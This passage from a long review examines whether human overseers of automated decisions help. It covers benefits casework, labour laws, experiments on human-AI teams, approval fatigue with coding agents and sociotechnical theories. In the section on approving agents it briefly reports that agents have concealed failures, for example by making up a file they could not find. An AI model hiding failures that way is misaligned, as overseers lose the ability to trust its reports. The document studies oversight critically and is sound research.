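They trace the problem to the metaphor of a human "in the loop". In a remotely controlled robot, information travels from the sensors to the operator, and instructions travel back to the motors, so there is a loop. A benefits decision has no such return path. The software takes in data from an employer, a bank and a form, and a letter goes to the claimant. In everyday use, if a colleague keeps you in the loop about a project, you receive the emails but probably don't have to do anything. A company can thus use a phrase that suggests control when someone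 merely receives information.

Wilson and colleagues would reserve the phrase for interactive machine learning, in which a person's feedback repeatedly changes the model. For any other system, they recommend asking what effect the human has on decisions and whether anyone has evidence of it. If there is no evident effect, they suspect humanwashing.

This is a good question to ask a salesman, but it is too strict as a general test. An official who explains a correct refusal doesn't affect the decision but may still be doing something valuable. The paper also makes a conceptual argument and doesn't count how many companies use the phrase misleadingly. It proposes surveying people who check AI decisions to find out how often they override them, and observing these people at work.

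### What labour advocates want

For unions, a human-in-the-loop requirement can save jobs. Khan calls such provisions a hard-won victory against total automation, but warns that employers can co-opt them. A business may keep a worker but stop letting her use her judgement, leaving her to monitor automated decisions with less authority and eventually lower pay. Customers hear that a human is involved, and the worker may be liable if the system causes harm.

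Khan therefore distinguishes simple review requirements from laws and bills that give workers a larger role. Some give the worker control of the system. The original version of a New York bill would have let media workers approve, change or reject AI-generated content in the newsroom. Others give more weight to the worker's assessment. A Washington bill, for example, would stop schools from disciplining students based on a predictive score without an independent human investigation. Others reserve whole tasks for people. An Illinois bill would bar AI from performing nursing assessments, writing care plans or making discharge decisions.

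The value of a right to refuse an output also depends on what happens to workers who exercise it. California's SB 1011 would give workers in critical infrastructure "unimpeded authority" to override an AI model. An earlier version would also have banned performance targets that might pressure them to accept the model's recommendations. Without that ban, an operator could have full legal authority to overrule the model and still have to explain to a manager why she did it so often.

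Washington's health insurance law is the best test of the claim that mandates narrow jobs, because most of it has been in force since June. Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Second Substitute Senate Bill 5395* (2026) passed the Senate 49 to 0 and the House 94 to 0. It requires reviewers to do more than sign a denial of care. They must first evaluate the specific clinical issues, as the National Law Review explains.

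Supporters of the bill wanted to prevent cases like the one at the insurer Cigna. In 2022, its doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months with the help of an algorithm, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to Washington Senate Democrats' *Orwall prior authorization bill heard in House committee* (2026). That comes to about 100 hours in total. If insurers comply with the new law, their doctors will have more to do than Cigna's did.

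Doctors had an interest in this result. WSMA (2026), the state medical association's account, says the association helped develop the bill with the state's hospital association and a group of surgeons. Many doctors deal with insurers' reviewers mainly when they are trying to get treatment approved for a patient, so they had reason to want careful reviews even if their own jobs were safe. That is a reason to doubt that the bill presents a warm-body role as a corrective one.

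### Is the law responsible?

The Cigna figure shows how narrow a reviewer's job can become, but it doesn't explain why. Cigna's management set the pace of work, presumably to save money, and that may be why the doctor had only 1.2 seconds. If Cigna also needed a doctor's name on each denial for legal reasons, the law may explain why a doctor was involved at all.

A requirement narrows a person's job only if they would otherwise have had a broader one. Michigan promised to involve a human in every fraud determination by its MIDAS software only after a class-action lawsuit, and even a narrow role there was broader than no role.

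To separate the law's effects from those of cost-cutting, researchers would have to compare similar workplaces with and without the requirement, before and after it took effect. They could do this with an insurer that uses the same software in Washington and in a state without such a law, comparing how long its doctors spend on each denial, how often they disagree with the software and whether they contact the treating doctor. The Washington law is probably not the cause if the job narrows in both states, but it has protected the job if the work widens only in Washington.

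The AI Act's delayed start allows another comparison. Some benefits offices will install software before December 2027 and may stay outside the high-risk rules until 2030, while others will buy similar software later and have to comply at once. Researchers could record now whether caseworkers speak to claimants, write reasons and investigate unusual income, then check later which of these tasks have disappeared in each group. The comparison would be imperfect because offices that hurry to avoid the rules may also be more likely to cut jobs.

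Job descriptions would help to show whether the law narrowed people's work. If an office deleted "explain decisions to claimants" from a caseworker's duties when rewriting them to match Article 14, that would be good evidence that it did. Critics would have to find another cause if the office had deleted the line in a budget round five years earlier.

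## How well do people perform as overseers, and why?

A benefits office can require a caseworker to check its software's decisions without knowing how well she does it. To find out, the office has to count both the wrong decisions she corrects and the correct ones she makes wrong. Oversight rules focus mostly on the corrections. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an overview by psychologists, points out that people sometimes introduce errors into output that was accurate or fair before they intervened.

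### How a reviewer can add errors

Suppose software makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 20 wrong. A reviewer checks them all and corrects half of the errors, which leaves 10. She wrongly reverses only 3 per cent of the 980 correct decisions, but that adds about 29 errors. Her review therefore raises the total from 20 errors to about 39.

To find the point at which review stops helping, let N be the number of decisions, e the share that the software gets wrong, c the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, and r the share of correct decisions that she wrongly reverses. After review, the number of errors is:

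N × [e(1 − c) + r(1 − e)]

The first term is the errors she misses and the second is the errors she adds. Without her there would be N × e errors, so she reduces the total only if the errors she removes outnumber the ones she adds:

N × c × e > N × r × (1 − e), or r < ce / (1 − e)

In this example the limit is 0.5 × 0.02 / 0.98, which is about 1 per cent. If she wrongly reverses more than 10 of the 980 correct decisions, the office would make fewer errors without her. The limit depends heavily on how accurate the software is. The table assumes that the reviewer always catches half of the software's errors.

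| Software errors in 1,000 decisions | Wrong reversals at which review stops helping |
|---|---|
| 200 | 100 of 800 correct decisions (12.5%) |
| 100 | 50 of 900 (5.6%) |
| 20 | 10 of 980 (1.0%) |
| 2 | 1 of 998 (0.1%) |

This quantifies Bainbridge's irony that a person is asked to monitor a machine that does the job better than she does. The reviewer can't easily solve this problem by reversing fewer decisions, because she would probably catch fewer errors too.

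An office can quickly check which side of the limit it is on by having an expert study a sample of the reversed decisions, without reopening the other files. Reversing a wrong yes-or-no decision always makes it right, so review reduces errors exactly when more than half of the reversals are correct. In the example, only 10 of about 39 reversals would be correct.

The calculation treats all errors as equally bad, but often they aren't. Suppose all 1,000 decisions are refusals, and the office considers it five times worse to refuse someone who qualifies than to pay someone who doesn't. The limit then rises to about 5 per cent, so the reviewer who wrongly reverses 3 per cent is worth having after all.

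### People and AI, alone and together

Few experiments report both c and r, but many compare how people and AI perform separately and together. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 such experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Most of the experiments used older predictive systems rather than generative AI. The paper expresses each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores, so that an experiment on medical diagnosis can be compared with one on hotel reviews.

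People working with AI did better than people working alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

That second average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding people made its results worse (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a team of researchers who used the same screen, the same pool of participants and equally accurate AI for different tasks:

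| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% correct | 55% correct | 69% correct |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% correct | 81% correct | 90% correct |

If the AI checked 1,000 hotel reviews for fakes on its own, it would make 270 mistakes, and involving people would raise this to 310. For 1,000 bird pictures, involving people would cut the mistakes from 270 to 100. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know better when to overrule the AI. People who detect fake reviews only slightly better than chance have little basis for deciding which of its answers to reject.

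The right comparison depends on the alternative. If caseworkers would otherwise decide every claim alone, the office should ask whether the software helps them, and on average it probably does. But an oversight rule usually adds people to software that could run without them, so their joint performance should be compared with that of the software alone. On that comparison, the experiments are much less encouraging.

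The results also varied by type of task. About 85 per cent of them came from tasks in which people chose among fixed options, and there the combination of person and AI did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.27). Approving a benefit claim is this type of task. In tasks such as writing or drawing, the combination did slightly better, but by too little to rule out chance. Telling people how confident the AI was, or explaining its answer, made no significant difference.

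The same researchers have since repeated their analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), using AI agents to search for experiments, read the papers and extract the numbers. By 26 October 2026, the agents had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with generative AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). Only 171 of the results included a measurement of the AI alone. In those, people with AI again did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18).

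The loss looks larger than in 2024, but the intervals overlap and the tasks were different, so this is weak evidence that people have become worse at working with AI. People and AI together did better when they handled different parts of a task. Explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone, unlike in the earlier analysis. Both findings are exploratory, since experiments that divide the work may differ from the others in other ways.

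The agents may also have missed or misread papers, and the researchers themselves checked only 30 papers at each stage. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, so it probably covers few of the latest models.

### What officials do with advice

Most participants in these experiments were not officials with legal duties. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, looked at what governments expect of such officials and whether research supports it. He collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other official texts from around the world, and sorted them by what they emphasise:

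- Twenty restrict decisions that software makes alone, as Article 22 of the GDPR does.
- Fourteen stress that an official has discretion to overrule the software. Ten of these concern risk scores in American criminal justice and child welfare.
- Seven require human involvement to be "meaningful", usually because a person could otherwise just sign.

Green argues that little evidence supports any of these approaches. Restricting fully automated decisions has no effect in a criminal court, where a judge already makes the final decision. Discretion helps only if officials overrule the software at the right times. Policies that require meaningful involvement call for officials to understand the algorithm and not depend on it, but don't define how much understanding or independence is enough.

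The evidence he cites comes from older systems, mainly risk scores and face recognition. London police who used live face recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges, by contrast, often disagreed with their risk scores, typically to detain someone whom the software recommended releasing. In several studies they were also harsher on Black defendants than on White defendants with the same score.

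The evidence from courts is harder to interpret than Green allows. If a judge detains a defendant whom the software recommended releasing, nobody finds out whether the defendant would have committed a crime if released, so more detention doesn't in itself prove that judges were wrong. The racial difference is more worrying, although judges see facts about a defendant that the score leaves out.

One of Green's own examples favours oversight. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, software estimates how likely the authorities are to remove a child from home within two years, and child welfare staff use the score when deciding which families to investigate. An evaluation found that the staff overrode many of the software's errors. Green treats this as an exception and would require agencies to prove that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm.

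### Recruiters, lenders and a biased adviser

Preventing discrimination is one of the main reasons for requiring human overseers, and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether they do it. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals from Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023 for *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

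Before that, 528 members of the public had acted as applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they received a loan and chose how much to repay. The researchers then trained random forests, an older technique that combines many simple decision trees, to predict who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The "fair" models ignored both.

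Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times. Some had no AI, some had advice from a fair model, and some from a generic one. The researchers told those with a model whether it used gender and nationality. They paid each professional according to how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

The professionals followed the fair and the generic models equally often. Even when the model gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time. Most of them would have earned more by always following the advice.

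Despite this, the advice changed whom the professionals chose. Without AI, they favoured women. With a fair model this preference disappeared, and with a generic model they discriminated against women. The fair models did not reduce the professionals' bias based on nationality.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals suffered from algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take advice from software, rather than automation bias, which the AI Act specifically warns overseers about. Even a recruiter who often disagrees with her software can pass its bias on to hundreds of applicants if it slightly tilts each of her choices.

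The researchers also conclude that people followed the generic models more when the models' recommendations matched their own preferences. This doesn't fit well with the researchers' own analysis, in which the professionals' preferences influenced their choices about as much with a generic model as with a fair model or no model.

Earlier research also supports this idea. Gaudeul and colleagues cite Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, who had participants judge teachers with the help of a prediction that contradicted other evidence. Participants showed no automation bias, but they were more willing to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. It made no significant difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert. Gaudeul and colleagues also cite Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, who found that officials trust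 AI recommendations that confirm their professional judgement. If so, review is weakest when the software's bias matches the reviewer's own, because the reviewer will not notice it.

Gaudeul and colleagues also interviewed 13 of the professionals, who said they would put their company's interests above their own view of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule the software. They had no employer to please in the experiment, so professionals at an actual bank might resist a biased model even less if the bias was profitable.

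### What an overseer needs

These results raise the question of what a good overseer would have that these people lacked. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) derives four conditions from the aim of reducing risk, and defines an effective overseer as someone who meets all four.

| Condition | What it means | How a caseworker could lack it |
|---|---|---|
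| Causal power | She can make a real difference to the system or its effects | The letters have left before her correction reaches the system |
| Epistemic access | She knows enough about the situation, including what would reduce the risk | Her screen doesn't show the payslip |
| Self-control | She can choose any available course of action and carry it out | After hours of nearly identical claims, she can't keep her mind on them |
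| Fitting intentions | She wants to reduce the risk, with suitable regard for everyone's interests | She mainly wants to meet her daily target |

According to Sterz and colleagues, anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for what happens. An overseer who meets all four also wants the right things. Their account gives a philosophical reason to object to Elish's moral crumple zone. If the caseworker's stop button is broken, she is not an effective overseer, and the office can't fairly blame her for failing to stop anything. Sterz and colleagues leave legal liability aside.

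The conditions can help explain why oversight failed, but an office can't use them to determine whether oversight is working. A caseworker needs "sufficient" knowledge, and how much is sufficient depends on the software. If she wrongly reverses 3 per cent of correct decisions, she may know enough to oversee software that gets 100 in 1,000 wrong, but not software that gets 20 in 1,000 wrong, because she would then introduce more errors than she could correct. The office would have to count errors to discover this, since examining her training or her screen wouldn't be enough.

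Some measures also help with one condition but hurt another. Making overseers explain their decisions may keep them attentive. But if they have to file a report only when they overrule the software, some will accept a bad decision to avoid the paperwork.

The EDPS adopts a version of the four conditions that replaces self-control with agency, meaning the ability to overrule the system when appropriate. A caseworker whose manager forbids corrections lacks agency, and the office can fix that much more easily than a tired caseworker's lack of self-control.

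It also describes 12 common assumptions about oversight as flawed. The two about the technology are that a system will operate only in the conditions its designers expected and that it will hand unusual cases over to a person. Seven are about how people and systems interact, including the assumptions that operators have the authority to decide and that explanations improve oversight. The other three are that operators know what to do, are capable of doing it and have the right intentions.

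Polish job centres are an example of overseers lacking authority. Between 2014 and 2019, they used software that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help each person received. Advisers could change the category, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared questions from their superiors.

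In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, software compared tax records with the income welfare recipients had declared and produced debt notices when the two didn't match. Employees were supposed to review the notices, but management set targets for the number issued, and many employees processed them without proper review. The EDPS believes the employees had the power and understanding to stop wrong notices, so it classifies this as a problem of intentions, though blaming the targets would be at least as accurate.

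In a 2023 experiment, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from AI. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, regardless of their experience. In a 2021 experiment, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. They chose less accurately when the software gave a wrong recommendation with a limited but easily understood explanation. The second result is a reason not to read too much into the 2026 finding that explanations are associated with better results, because an explanation can help people on average and still mislead them when they most need to disagree.

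The EDPS also rejects the assumption that oversight can make up for a bad system. IBM's Watson for Oncology sometimes recommended unsafe cancer treatments, and its providers relied on oncologists to catch the errors, but many lacked the time or tools. Green similarly argues that a promise of human oversight lets government agencies adopt algorithms they should have rejected.

These cases show how oversight can fail, but not how often it does. The EDPS picked them to illustrate its warnings. Successes would have been harder to find, since a wrong refusal that a caseworker corrects doesn't normally become a scandal.

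### Approving what an agent does

With AI agents, ordinary users become the overseers. A coding agent, for example, may ask its user for permission and wait for the answer before it runs a command or changes a file.

Suppose the agent asks for permission 100 times in one afternoon, and one of the commands would delete data she needs. Spending 30 seconds on each request would take her 50 minutes, and 99 of the requests would be harmless. She may well stop reading them after the first 40 or so. Mitchell and colleagues call this approval fatigue.

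The user also has a conflict of interest that the caseworker doesn't. She asked the agent to do the work and wants it finished, so every careful check delays her own project. Sterz and colleagues warn that combining the roles of overseer and user can undermine an overseer's intentions, and an agent's user is normally also its overseer.

The overseer may also not know enough to judge the request. An agent produces plans, reasoning, commands and results faster than anyone can read them. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers took shortcuts, such as trusting an agent to follow its stated plan or assuming that code was correct because it passed its tests. These shortcuts are sensible ways to save time, but they fail when the plan is misleading. Agents have also concealed failures, for instance by making up a file they couldn't find.

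Mitchell and colleagues mainly argue that overseeing an agent damages the abilities that oversight requires. A developer who lets an agent write her code gets less practice and gradually becomes worse at noticing mistakes. A beginner may never learn to notice them. They also describe how the damage could spread. If a company trains its next agent on users' approvals, a tired user who approves a confident summary without reading it trains that agent to write more summaries like it.

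This is a plausible extension of Bainbridge's argument about fading skills, but the evidence for agents is still limited. It consists largely of users' reports and research on other uses of AI. In one study, people who wrote essays with a language model showed weaker connectivity between brain regions. But writing an essay with AI differs from supervising an agent, and weaker connectivity during a task doesn't establish that anyone has lost a skill. To establish that, researchers would have to test people without AI before and after months of using it.

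Mitchell and colleagues argue that people may not adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They point out that a search engine only returns pages for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user is expected to authorise. They add that agents are improving faster than researchers can study their effects on people. Users will surely learn some things, such as to be careful with commands that delete files, but what they learn about one agent may not apply to its replacement a few months later.

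One of their proposals would at least provide better data. An organisation can plant known errors in an agent's output and count how many the user catches, which measures c directly. To estimate r, the organisation would also have to count how many harmless actions the user refuses.

### Is it the people, the arrangement or the division?

Overseers could perform badly because they lack the ability, because organisations arrange the work badly, or because no arrangement that adds a human checker to a capable machine can succeed.

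The results for hotel reviews and birds are hard to explain by individual weakness, because people from the same pool made the AI's results worse in one task and much better in the other. The radiologists' results are also hard to explain this way, since experience did not protect them from wrong suggestions. Individual ability still matters to some extent. Sterz and colleagues cite evidence that people become better at recognising a system's errors if their training includes examples of errors.

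There is more evidence that the arrangement is at fault. Managers discouraged or penalised careful review by Polish advisers and Robodebt employees, so we can't tell how well they would have done otherwise. The experiments are limited in a different way, because in over 95 per cent of the systems in the 2024 meta-analysis, the AI gave advice and a person then made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. In those, people and AI together did slightly better than either alone, but three experiments are too few to rule out chance.

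Sterz and colleagues mention another arrangement that has worked for certain tasks. The software proposes a set of answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, say 95 per cent. If the set has only one answer, that answer stands, and if it has several, a person must choose among them. People and software together made more accurate decisions when the software restricted people's choices in this way. The person doesn't have to look for rare errors among hundreds of correct answers, and she can't overrule the software when it proposes only one answer. But if that answer is wrong, nobody will correct it.

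Whether the division of work itself must fail depends on what the person knows that the software doesn't. If she has the same information and is worse at using it, asking her to check every case will probably add errors, and the problem grows as the software improves. If the software makes two errors in 1,000 decisions, then even if she catches both, she must wrongly reverse at most one correct decision to reduce the total, and that standard seems unrealistic for anyone.

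In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the researchers deliberately gave the professionals and the models the same information. The professionals said in interviews that their strength was in assessing an applicant's particular situation, which the experiment gave them no opportunity to do. The results therefore apply better to a caseworker who sees only the software's summary than to one who can telephone an employer.

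This may also be why adding people sometimes works well. Michigan's unemployment agency was wrong far less often when a human had reviewed its software's fraud accusations. The software was so unreliable that a reviewer could hardly do harm by reversing its decisions. In the benefits office, a caseworker who has time to open the payslip can recognise the overdue wages, even if the software is better than she is at almost everything else.

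## What do sociotechnical theories study instead?

Whether a caseworker has time to open the payslip depends on how many colleagues she has, how the provider designed her screen and when the letters go out. Several schools of research study people, machines, rules and the organisation together as one sociotechnical system, because each shapes what the others do. These schools agree much less on where such a system ends or whether the human has a special place in it.

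### The same machines in two coal mines

The idea came from British coal mines after the Second World War. Miners had once worked in small groups that each did the whole job. The longwall method replaced these groups with teams of 40 to 50 men, who worked along a much longer coal face over three shifts, each with a specific task. In *Some social and psychological consequences of the Longwall Method of coal-getting*, Trist and Bamforth (1951) examined how this change affected the miners as a group.

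Trist (1981), in *The evolution of socio-technical systems*, recalls that Ken Bamforth, a former miner, went back to his old colliery in Yorkshire and found men in a new seam who swapped roles and shifts and largely supervised themselves. A manager had devised the technical scheme, but the men had proposed how to staff it. They were seldom absent and produced a lot of coal, unlike the men in the conventional parts of the same pit. Trist concluded that engineers were wrong to assume that a technology dictates how people organise their work. He wanted them to look for the best match between the social and technical arrangements. He also wanted the individual to complement the machine instead of extending it, citing the same 1963 paper in which Jordan criticised the Fitts list.

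In *Alternative Work Organizations*, Trist, Higgin and colleagues compared two longwall coal faces at neighbouring pits that used the same cutting technology. At one, 38 men worked in 14 separate groups, each with its own task and pay. The cutters were paid by the yard, so they didn't mind leaving some coal for the fillers to dig out. The fillers were paid by the ton and gave little thought to how their roof supports would hamper the men on the next shift. At the other face, 41 men rotated among the tasks and shared one wage equally.

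| | 14 separate groups | One team |
|---|---|---|
| Working time spent outside the production cycle | 32% | Under 1% |
| Cycles behind schedule after the filling shift | 69% | 5% |
| Shifts missed | 20.0% | 8.2% |
| Output as a share of the face's estimated potential | 78% | 95% |

Most of the 32 per cent was work that one group had made for another. The men accepted this because they got paid for it.

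This comparison covers only one face of each kind, and Trist and colleagues expect that the best conventional faces would outperform the worst of the other kind. The two faces also had different pay systems, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from the way the men divided the work. A second comparison largely avoids this problem because its two self-organised teams worked adjacent faces in the same pit, with the same technology and pay agreement. The men in one team changed tasks more often, and that team consistently extracted 2 to 3 per cent more of the available coal. When the work became heavier, its one-day absences hardly changed, while the other team's doubled.

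The technology at these pits let the miners choose how to organise, but later technology did not. Allsop and Wray report in *The Rise and Fall of Autonomous Group Working in the British Coal Mining Industry* that the groups kept their autonomy through several new machines and pay systems. They finally lost it to full automation, which included surveillance systems that showed managers how the men worked.

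### How a cockpit remembers

Hutchins (1995), in *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*, applies the same approach to a task that takes two pilots about half an hour. He asks where the cockpit holds information and how that information changes before it leads to an action, which are questions psychologists usually ask about a person.

An airliner's wings give too little lift at low speed. As the aircraft slows down to land, the crew therefore enlarges the wings in stages by extending movable parts called slats and flaps. Each stage has a minimum safe speed, which depends on the aircraft's weight. On a McDonnell Douglas MD-80, the crew keeps track of these speeds as follows:

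1. About 25 to 30 minutes before landing, the pilot who is not flying reads the aircraft's weight from a display, say 121,600 pounds.
2. He turns to the card for 122,000 pounds in a booklet and puts it where both pilots can see it. The card gives a minimum of 227 knots with the slats and flaps in, 177 with the slats out, and so on down to a landing speed of 128.
3. He reads the speeds aloud and the other pilot repeats them. Each pilot slides four markers, called speed bugs, to the right places on the rim of his own airspeed dial.
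4. When the needle approaches a bug, the pilot who is flying calls for the next wing setting. The other pilot checks the speed and moves the lever.
5. On the final approach, both pilots compare their bugs with each other's and with the card. An orange bug marks the target speed, and the pilot who is not flying calls out any deviation of more than five knots.

By the fourth step, nobody has to remember a number, because the pilots can see how close the needle is to a marker. In Hutchins's view, the cockpit as a whole remembers the speeds, through the card, the spoken numbers, the speed bugs and the pilots. He denies that the bugs improve a pilot's own memory. He uses "memory" for any state that a system creates, keeps and later uses to organise what it does. That definition also covers a shopper with a list, so his claim is more modest than his title suggests.

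The orange bug shows how much can depend on an unplanned detail. Its base is about ten knots wide, so when the needle points to any part of it, the pilot can tell without subtracting that the speed is within five knots of the target. The engineers had only wanted a marker that was easy to find and didn't hide too much of the scale. They could have made it narrower without knowing that pilots would lose this way of checking their speed.

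The arrangement also affects which mistakes the crew can catch. If one pilot puts a bug in the wrong place, the two dials will differ, so the crew can notice. But if the pilot who is not flying picks the wrong card, both dials will show the same wrong speeds and match the card. The crew would then have to notice that the speeds look odd, or compare the weight printed on the card with the weight on the display a few inches above it. Because both pilots are relying on the same card, their checks are no more independent than those of the two officers who confirm a face-recognition match.

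Hutchins observed crews on more than 100 flights, but he bases this account mainly on an airline's operations manual. He doesn't count how many errors crews catch or compare this cockpit with a different one. He explains how the crew does the task, but we can't tell from his paper how much safer the arrangement makes it.

### Staying in control

Erik Hollnagel and David Woods wanted to help engineers build better systems. In *Joint Cognitive Systems* (2005), they treat people and machines as one unit and judge that unit by whether it stays in control, meaning that it keeps a process on course despite disturbances. They care more about what the unit does than about what happens in the operator's head.

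In sociotechnical theories, something belongs to the unit if it affects the unit's ability to stay in control and the unit can control it. If it matters but the unit can't control it, it belongs to the environment. For a driver and a car, the brakes are part of the unit and the weather is part of the environment. In the benefits office, the number of caseworkers is part of the unit. The employers' wage records matter just as much, but they belong to the environment unless the office can change how employers report wages, for example by making them label back pay.

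Hollnagel distinguishes four modes that describe how much control a unit has. In the scrambled mode, people choose their next action almost at random. In the opportunistic mode, they react to whatever stands out. In the tactical mode, they follow a known procedure, and in the strategic mode, they plan further ahead. The mode depends largely on whether they have enough time to understand the situation and act. A caseworker who has two minutes for a claim that needs ten will probably work in the opportunistic mode, reacting to whatever stands out on her screen. The office could hire more staff, send the letters later or redesign the screen, then count how many wrong refusals it stops in time. It can do this without first deciding whether the caseworker or the software was at fault.

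This approach needs someone to choose the goal. If the managers only want 1,000 letters to leave by five o'clock, an office that meets this goal has excellent control even if it wrongly refuses 100 people every day. Trist counts job satisfaction as an outcome alongside economic performance, so his approach includes workers' interests, but neither approach automatically includes the claimant's.

### What a photocopier could detect

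Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who worked at Xerox's research centre in California, studied how misunderstandings arise between people and a machine even when they are supposedly doing the same job. For *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), she filmed pairs of first-time users operating a large photocopier with a computerised help system. Working in pairs made them talk about what they were trying to do. The help system displayed instructions based on a plan they were presumed to be following.

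Suchman wrote up the recordings in four columns. Two covered what the users did, separating what the machine could detect from what it could not. The other two covered what the machine displayed and the designers' reasons for it. The machine could detect little more than a pressed button or an opened cover, so everything the users said, and every sign that they were confused, went into the column for what it could not detect. If users misunderstood an instruction but happened to press the expected button, the machine moved on to the next step. The users took the new display as a response to what they had meant to do, so a misunderstanding could continue for some time before anyone noticed.

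A person standing beside them would have heard the confusion and explained, but the help system had only its plan. Suchman argues that people use plans as a resource and adapt as the situation develops. Someone about to canoe through rapids may plan a route between the rocks, but once in the water she responds to the current.

Today's AI systems can process speech and video, so one might have detected that the users were confused. But an organisation often gives its software no more access than the photocopier had. The benefits office's log may record that a caseworker clicked "approve" after 90 seconds, but not that she had tried to phone the employer and got no answer. An auditor who sees only the log will count the click as agreement with the software.

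In *Human-Machine Reconfigurations* (2007), an expanded edition of the book, Suchman argues that people make the boundary between humans and machines through how they build, demonstrate and describe machines, rather than simply finding it. One of her examples is Kismet, a robotic head from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In films it seemed to respond to its designer's mood, but when Suchman and other visitors tried to interact with it, its reactions seemed random. The films made this ability look like the robot's own, although it depended partly on a practised human partner.

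It doesn't follow that humans and machines are interchangeable. Suchman accepts that they shape each other, but insists that they do so unequally, because people put these arrangements together in a way that machines do not. Hollnagel and Woods can set this inequality aside when they judge how well the whole system performs. In Suchman's view, a designer who ignores it will repeat the mistake made in the photocopier's design when designing the next machine.

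### On an equal footing with the machine

Posthumanist writers no longer treat the human as the centre from which to understand everything else, though some keep part of that view. *A Postphenomenological Guide to AI Regulation* (Wellner, 2024) belongs to postphenomenology, a school of philosophy that studies how technologies change what people perceive and do. Phenomenology traditionally attributes intentionality, the mind's directedness towards something, only to humans, but postphenomenology extends it to technologies. Wellner thinks that at a gate with face recognition, intentionality points from the algorithm to the traveller, because the algorithm identifies her and can keep the gate shut. But Wellner still distinguishes human from technological intentionality, and wants regulators to prevent AI from dominating people.

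Santuber, Costa Morais and Tica (2026) go further in *Dis/ordering AI–Human Oversight*, arguing that neither humans nor AI systems are superior to the other. They draw on the French philosopher Gilbert Simondon's idea that people and technical objects continually form each other, and that people become alienated from machines they fail to understand as part of their culture. They believe that the AI Act deepens this alienation by defining AI as "machine-based" and then adding a human to control it, and that Article 14 offers a reassuring fiction.

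They also argue that image-recognition software works on numbers people can't read by eye, and that the pictures on the overseer's screen are a translation made for people. Tica and Santuber (2025), in *Computing Human Overs[a]ight*, had already concluded that this makes oversight under Article 14 useless for software that analyses images in real time.

Santuber and colleagues want oversight to become a form of contestation, in which people collectively dispute what a system does instead of one person supervising it. To explore this, they built an installation for the 2025 Ars Electronica Festival in Linz. Software looked for weapons, armed officers, protests and attacks in documentary and surveillance footage, and visitors could press 34 red buttons that triggered a random assortment of small changes to the image processing. Visitors had no manual, and no button would stop the system from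 harming society. The installation is a good way to let people feel what it is like to have controls they don't understand, though it can't show that every overseer is in that position.

Santuber and colleagues misdescribe Article 14 in part of their argument. They write that its idea of supervision presupposes that machines don't influence human decisions, but the article includes a clause on automation bias. Their technical argument also proves less than they claim. A police officer can't read the numbers that led the software to match two faces, but she can look at the faces. The resemblance may fool her, but researchers can measure how often that happens.

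Their best point is that oversight by one person differs from collective oversight. Under Article 14, the overseer mostly checks whether the system is working properly. If software is supposed to flag protests as threats and does so accurately, the overseer may find nothing wrong, although many people would object to treating a protest as a threat at all. The GDPR lets people contest solely automated decisions, but only decisions about themselves and only after they are made. Collective contestation could happen earlier and address the system's purpose.

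However, this proposal doesn't need equality between humans and machines, and probably works better without it. Santuber and colleagues write that humans challenge the machine just as the machine challenges humans. But the warehouse worker wants her refusal reversed, not equality with the software, and somebody must have authority over the software to reverse it. Santuber and colleagues don't explain who would decide a dispute, though Krištofík, who shares their posthumanist outlook, does make a legal proposal.

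### Does the larger unit explain more?

Someone who prefers to treat humans and machines as separate can answer most of these theories with better measurements. The policymaker who expected too much of the caseworkers could have tested them with the software they use, without believing that an office can think or remember.

That answer is enough as long as nothing changes, but it doesn't explain why the caseworkers catch only 20 of the 100 errors, or what would help them catch more. If researchers had studied each coal cutter with his machine, they might have found the same skill and equipment at both pits. They would have missed the difference between the faces, which came from what each shift left for the next and whether its pay gave the men a reason to care. Studying each pilot with his own dial would likewise have shown two people correctly setting their bugs from the wrong card.

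Someone who defends studying the parts separately can add the next shift, the pay system and the card to the list of parts. But then she is studying the same thing as Trist and colleagues or Hutchins, and differs from them mainly in what she calls it. Hutchins also makes the stronger claim that larger systems have cognitive properties which we can't reduce to those of individual people. This is true of the cockpit if we look only at the pilots, but much less clear once we also describe the card, the bugs and how the pilots use them. The cockpit case gives us a good reason to observe the whole arrangement, but not to regard it as an additional thinker.

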